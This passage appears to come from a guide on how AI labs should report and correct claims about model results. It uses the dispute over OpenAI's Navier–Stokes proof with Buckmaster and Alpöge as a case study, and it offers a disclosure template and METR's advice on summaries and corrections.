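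On the evening of September 7, Buckmaster posted the pair's results with a statement about their dealings with OpenAI. OpenAI announced its proof 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* said Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. But Buckmaster himself wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether it had used his data, and was not accusing anyone.

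Sébastien Bubeck, who had negotiated for OpenAI, replied on X on September 8. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both his account and Buckmaster's.

| Point | Buckmaster | OpenAI and Bubeck | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI started | News of the pair's work had reached it | Rumours that Anthropic had solved two Millennium problems | OpenAI started after hearing rumours that turned out to concern the pair |
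| The method | OpenAI took the same unusual route | The model got there without seeing the pair's work | Both build on research that others had published |
| Human input | More than Bubeck first said | "very little" | Staff steered the agents several times |
| Credit for Alpöge | Bubeck twice said he wanted him removed as an author | Bubeck meant only a paper on OpenAI's own proof | Nobody independent has examined the private calls |
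| The pair's drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | He asked whether OpenAI had trained on them and got no answer | Nobody looked at them, but indirect use in training is possible | Unresolved |

The similar method is weak evidence of copying. The Clay Institute's official wording includes four statements, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. The two that describe a singularity allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI explains in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that staff gave the different versions to separate groups of agents, so some agents had the force in their instructions from the start. The agents could also read a stored copy of the web. The European Mathematical Society notes in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng,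 whom OpenAI's paper cites. Buckmaster and Alpöge had started from the same line of research.

But even a vague report that the pair had succeeded with an outside force would have been a valuable hint, and the only evidence that OpenAI had no such hint is its own word. The model also solved an Euler problem without any outside force. Scientific American reported that Bubeck said at a press briefing that the model's method was totally different from the pair's. If he is right, this supports OpenAI's claim that it reached the Euler result independently, but it doesn't directly support the same claim about Navier–Stokes.

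The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI wrote that no specific user data was accessed to solve the problem, but acknowledged that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. According to TNW, it would help settle the question to know which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on data from them, and to see the agents' logs. Until then, scientists with valuable unpublished work have a reason to check the data terms of any AI tool they use.

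Bubeck also apologised for asking why Buckmaster would risk his career by going public. Buckmaster had taken the question as a threat, while Bubeck said he was reacting to accusations he considered unfounded and withdrew the remark at once. The exchange took place on a call, so outsiders can't check either account, though they can check Bubeck's first text message to Alpöge, since a screenshot circulated and he confirmed it was real. People negotiating a joint announcement would do well to put every offer in writing.

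The mathematics is much more settled than the personal dispute. OpenAI published the paper and the Lean code, and acknowledged that the pair had been first with the forced Euler result. It also said it did not intend to claim the prize. Nobody could have claimed it in September, because the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts no direct submissions and waits for at least two years after publication in an approved outlet (*Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2018). TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* therefore made a poor inference when it took OpenAI's statement as a sign of doubt, arguing that a company that had unambiguously solved the problem would claim the money.

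Buckmaster and Alpöge published their result 23 days after finding it, and still did so in a hurry because of the rumours. They could have posted a short, dated note in August with the formal proof attached, and a readable paper later. Alpöge announced his result on the six-dimensional sphere quickly that month, and other mathematicians criticised the write-up. When a computer has checked a result, a bad write-up is probably a smaller problem than publishing second, because the write-up can be improved later.

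OpenAI had no duty to stay off a famous open problem, but it could have contacted the pair when it heard the rumours instead of after finishing its own proof. It would then have learned before finishing, rather than after, that they had solved Euler and not Navier–Stokes. The two sides could have agreed on dates and credit before either had something to lose.

### A template for the post

A post should tell readers enough to judge the finding without asking the author for more. In most cases, eight pieces of information are enough.

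| Item | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | What the model did, in words that an expert would accept |
| Model version | The exact name, or that it is unreleased or still in training |
| Conditions | Test or real use, instructions, tools, time and computing |
| Attempt count | All problems, prompts or runs tried, including failures |
| Human help | Who chose the task, what hints they gave, and who selected the answer |
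| Who checked | Names or groups, whether they work for the company, and what they checked |
| Known limits | What the result does not cover, especially what readers are likely to assume |
| Evidence | A link to the paper, transcript, code or data |

The line about human help is the hardest to write honestly, because staff easily forget what they told the model. Anthropic handled it well for the AES attack by printing the prompts, including their spelling mistakes. The prompts show that Claude at first insisted that nothing better could be found, and that a researcher had to tell it to keep looking for new attacks. None of them contained any cryptography, so readers can see that the researcher pushed Claude to continue but didn't supply the ideas, which the phrase "mostly autonomously" would not have conveyed.

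Bubeck's first message to Alpöge makes a good exercise, since it later spread on X like a post. In it he said that an internal model had produced a proof of Navier–Stokes "with very little human input". By volume that is fair, as the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem. But readers will take it to mean that someone typed in the question and waited. "A proof of Navier–Stokes" is also too broad, because the result depends on an outside force. Scientific American explains that most experts write the problem without one, since they assumed it made no difference. Using the facts that OpenAI has published, a fuller version might read:

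> An unreleased OpenAI model has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down. A fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it. This settles the Millennium problem as the Clay Institute worded it (statements C and D). The case without a force is still open.
>
> The model is more capable than GPT-6 Astra and still in training, and we switched to a newer version partway through. About 10,000 agents worked together, with tools for running code and a stored copy of the web. They finished 88 hours after we launched the first agents, and the computing cost millions of dollars.
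>
> We tried all six open Millennium problems and a few others, then moved agents to this one when it looked most promising. Staff also gave them our model's solution to a related problem and passed ideas between groups. Nobody on our team is an expert on fluids.
>
> GPT-6 Astra wrote a formal version of the proof, and Lean accepted it. The approach builds on work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. Paper and code: [link]

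The sentence naming earlier mathematicians is not one of the eight items, but any claim to have solved an open problem needs one. Most of the anger in September was about credit, and a post that followed every line of the template could still have caused it. In a declaration described in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, mathematicians also ask researchers to disclose the tools they used and to remain responsible for correctness themselves.

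OpenAI's account still has one gap, since it mentions no outside mathematician who read the paper before publication. A writer who finds such a gap should fill it or admit it in a short sentence, such as "No outside expert has read this yet."

### Making the short version accurate

Few people will read four paragraphs, and others will shorten them. *Notes on Scientific Communication at METR* (METR, 2025) describes how METR dealt with this when it published a surprising result. In its experiment, experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them faster, but they worked more slowly with the tools than without them. METR's staff worried that people would conclude that AI is useless for programming, which the staff did not believe.

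METR's researchers considered leading with the finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, because the evidence for it was stronger and it seemed more likely to hold in other settings. But they were confident that they had also measured a real slowdown. That result was hard to reconcile with METR's other work, which showed AI improving fast, and playing it down would have meant filtering the evidence through their own opinions, which might be wrong. So they put the slowdown in the title of the main chart.

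They also expected people to share the chart without the paper, so they put as much context as they could into the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size of the projects, and the number of developers and tasks. They had learned to do this from an earlier paper on how long a task AI can complete. Many readers thought that result applied to all tasks, when METR meant only software tasks that a computer can score. The paper discussed this limitation at length, but METR later wished it had explained the limitation more clearly in places such as the blog post.

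METR's general rule is to give the most accurate description possible at each length, from one sentence to the full report. If researchers don't write the one-sentence version, someone who knows less about the work will. For the Navier–Stokes result, this version fits within the 280 characters of a standard post on X, where any link counts as 23:

> An unreleased OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The unforced case is still open. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours; staff steered them. Lean checked the proof. Paper and code: [link]

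It drops the attempt count and the cost, which readers can find through the link. It keeps the outside force, because readers who don't know about it will misunderstand the theorem. A condition belongs in the first post of a thread if leaving it out would make readers believe something false, as happened with Bowman's post about Claude Opus 4.

### Correcting a post

By the time an author notices a mistake in a post, other people may have reposted it, taken screenshots of it or quoted it in news articles. The author can delete the post, correct it visibly or reply to it.

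Deleting a post also removes its reposts, so it is the best way to stop a false claim from spreading further on X. Screenshots and quotations remain, however, and readers can no longer compare them with the original. For example, news articles still quote Weil's words about the Erdős problems. Pages that embedded the post itself may show a gap. One copy of Mashable's Olympiad article has notices that posts are unavailable, but it is unclear whether somebody removed them or they failed to load. Deleting a post without an explanation also does nothing to correct people who already believed the claim.

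A visible correction keeps the item online and marks what changed. Anthropic's HAWK announcement ends with a note that it updated an academic affiliation on July 29, the day after publication. Anyone with a July 28 copy can tell from the note that their copy is out of date and that the cryptography did not change. The note would be better if it also included the old wording. On X, an edit works in much the same way, if the site still allows one. Otherwise, the author has to write a new post that quotes the mistake and explains what was wrong.

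A reply doesn't change the original post, and people who see a repost or screenshot of the original usually won't see the reply. Replies therefore suit additions and apologies better than corrections of fact. Kakaes reported that Alpöge accepted blame in a later post for his write-up on the six-dimensional sphere. The later post was enough because his claim didn't need correcting.

A longer follow-up can help when a misreading persists. In January 2026, METR published *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, in which Thomas Kwa answered misinterpretations of the paper on task length. This was ten months after the paper, too late for most people who had misread it, but anyone who encounters a misreading now can link to the clarification.

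None of these methods changes what a news site has already published. On September 8, TNW reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted preprints and Lean code, whereas OpenAI had announced its result without yet publishing a proof. OpenAI posted its paper and code within a day, but someone who finds the article through a search may not know that. An author who corrects a post should therefore send the correction to the reporters and the largest accounts that repeated the claim.

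If a post's central claim is false, the author should publish a correction that quotes the old wording, then delete the original so that its reposts disappear too. If the post reveals a security hole or someone's private data, the author should delete it immediately and explain afterwards without repeating the details.
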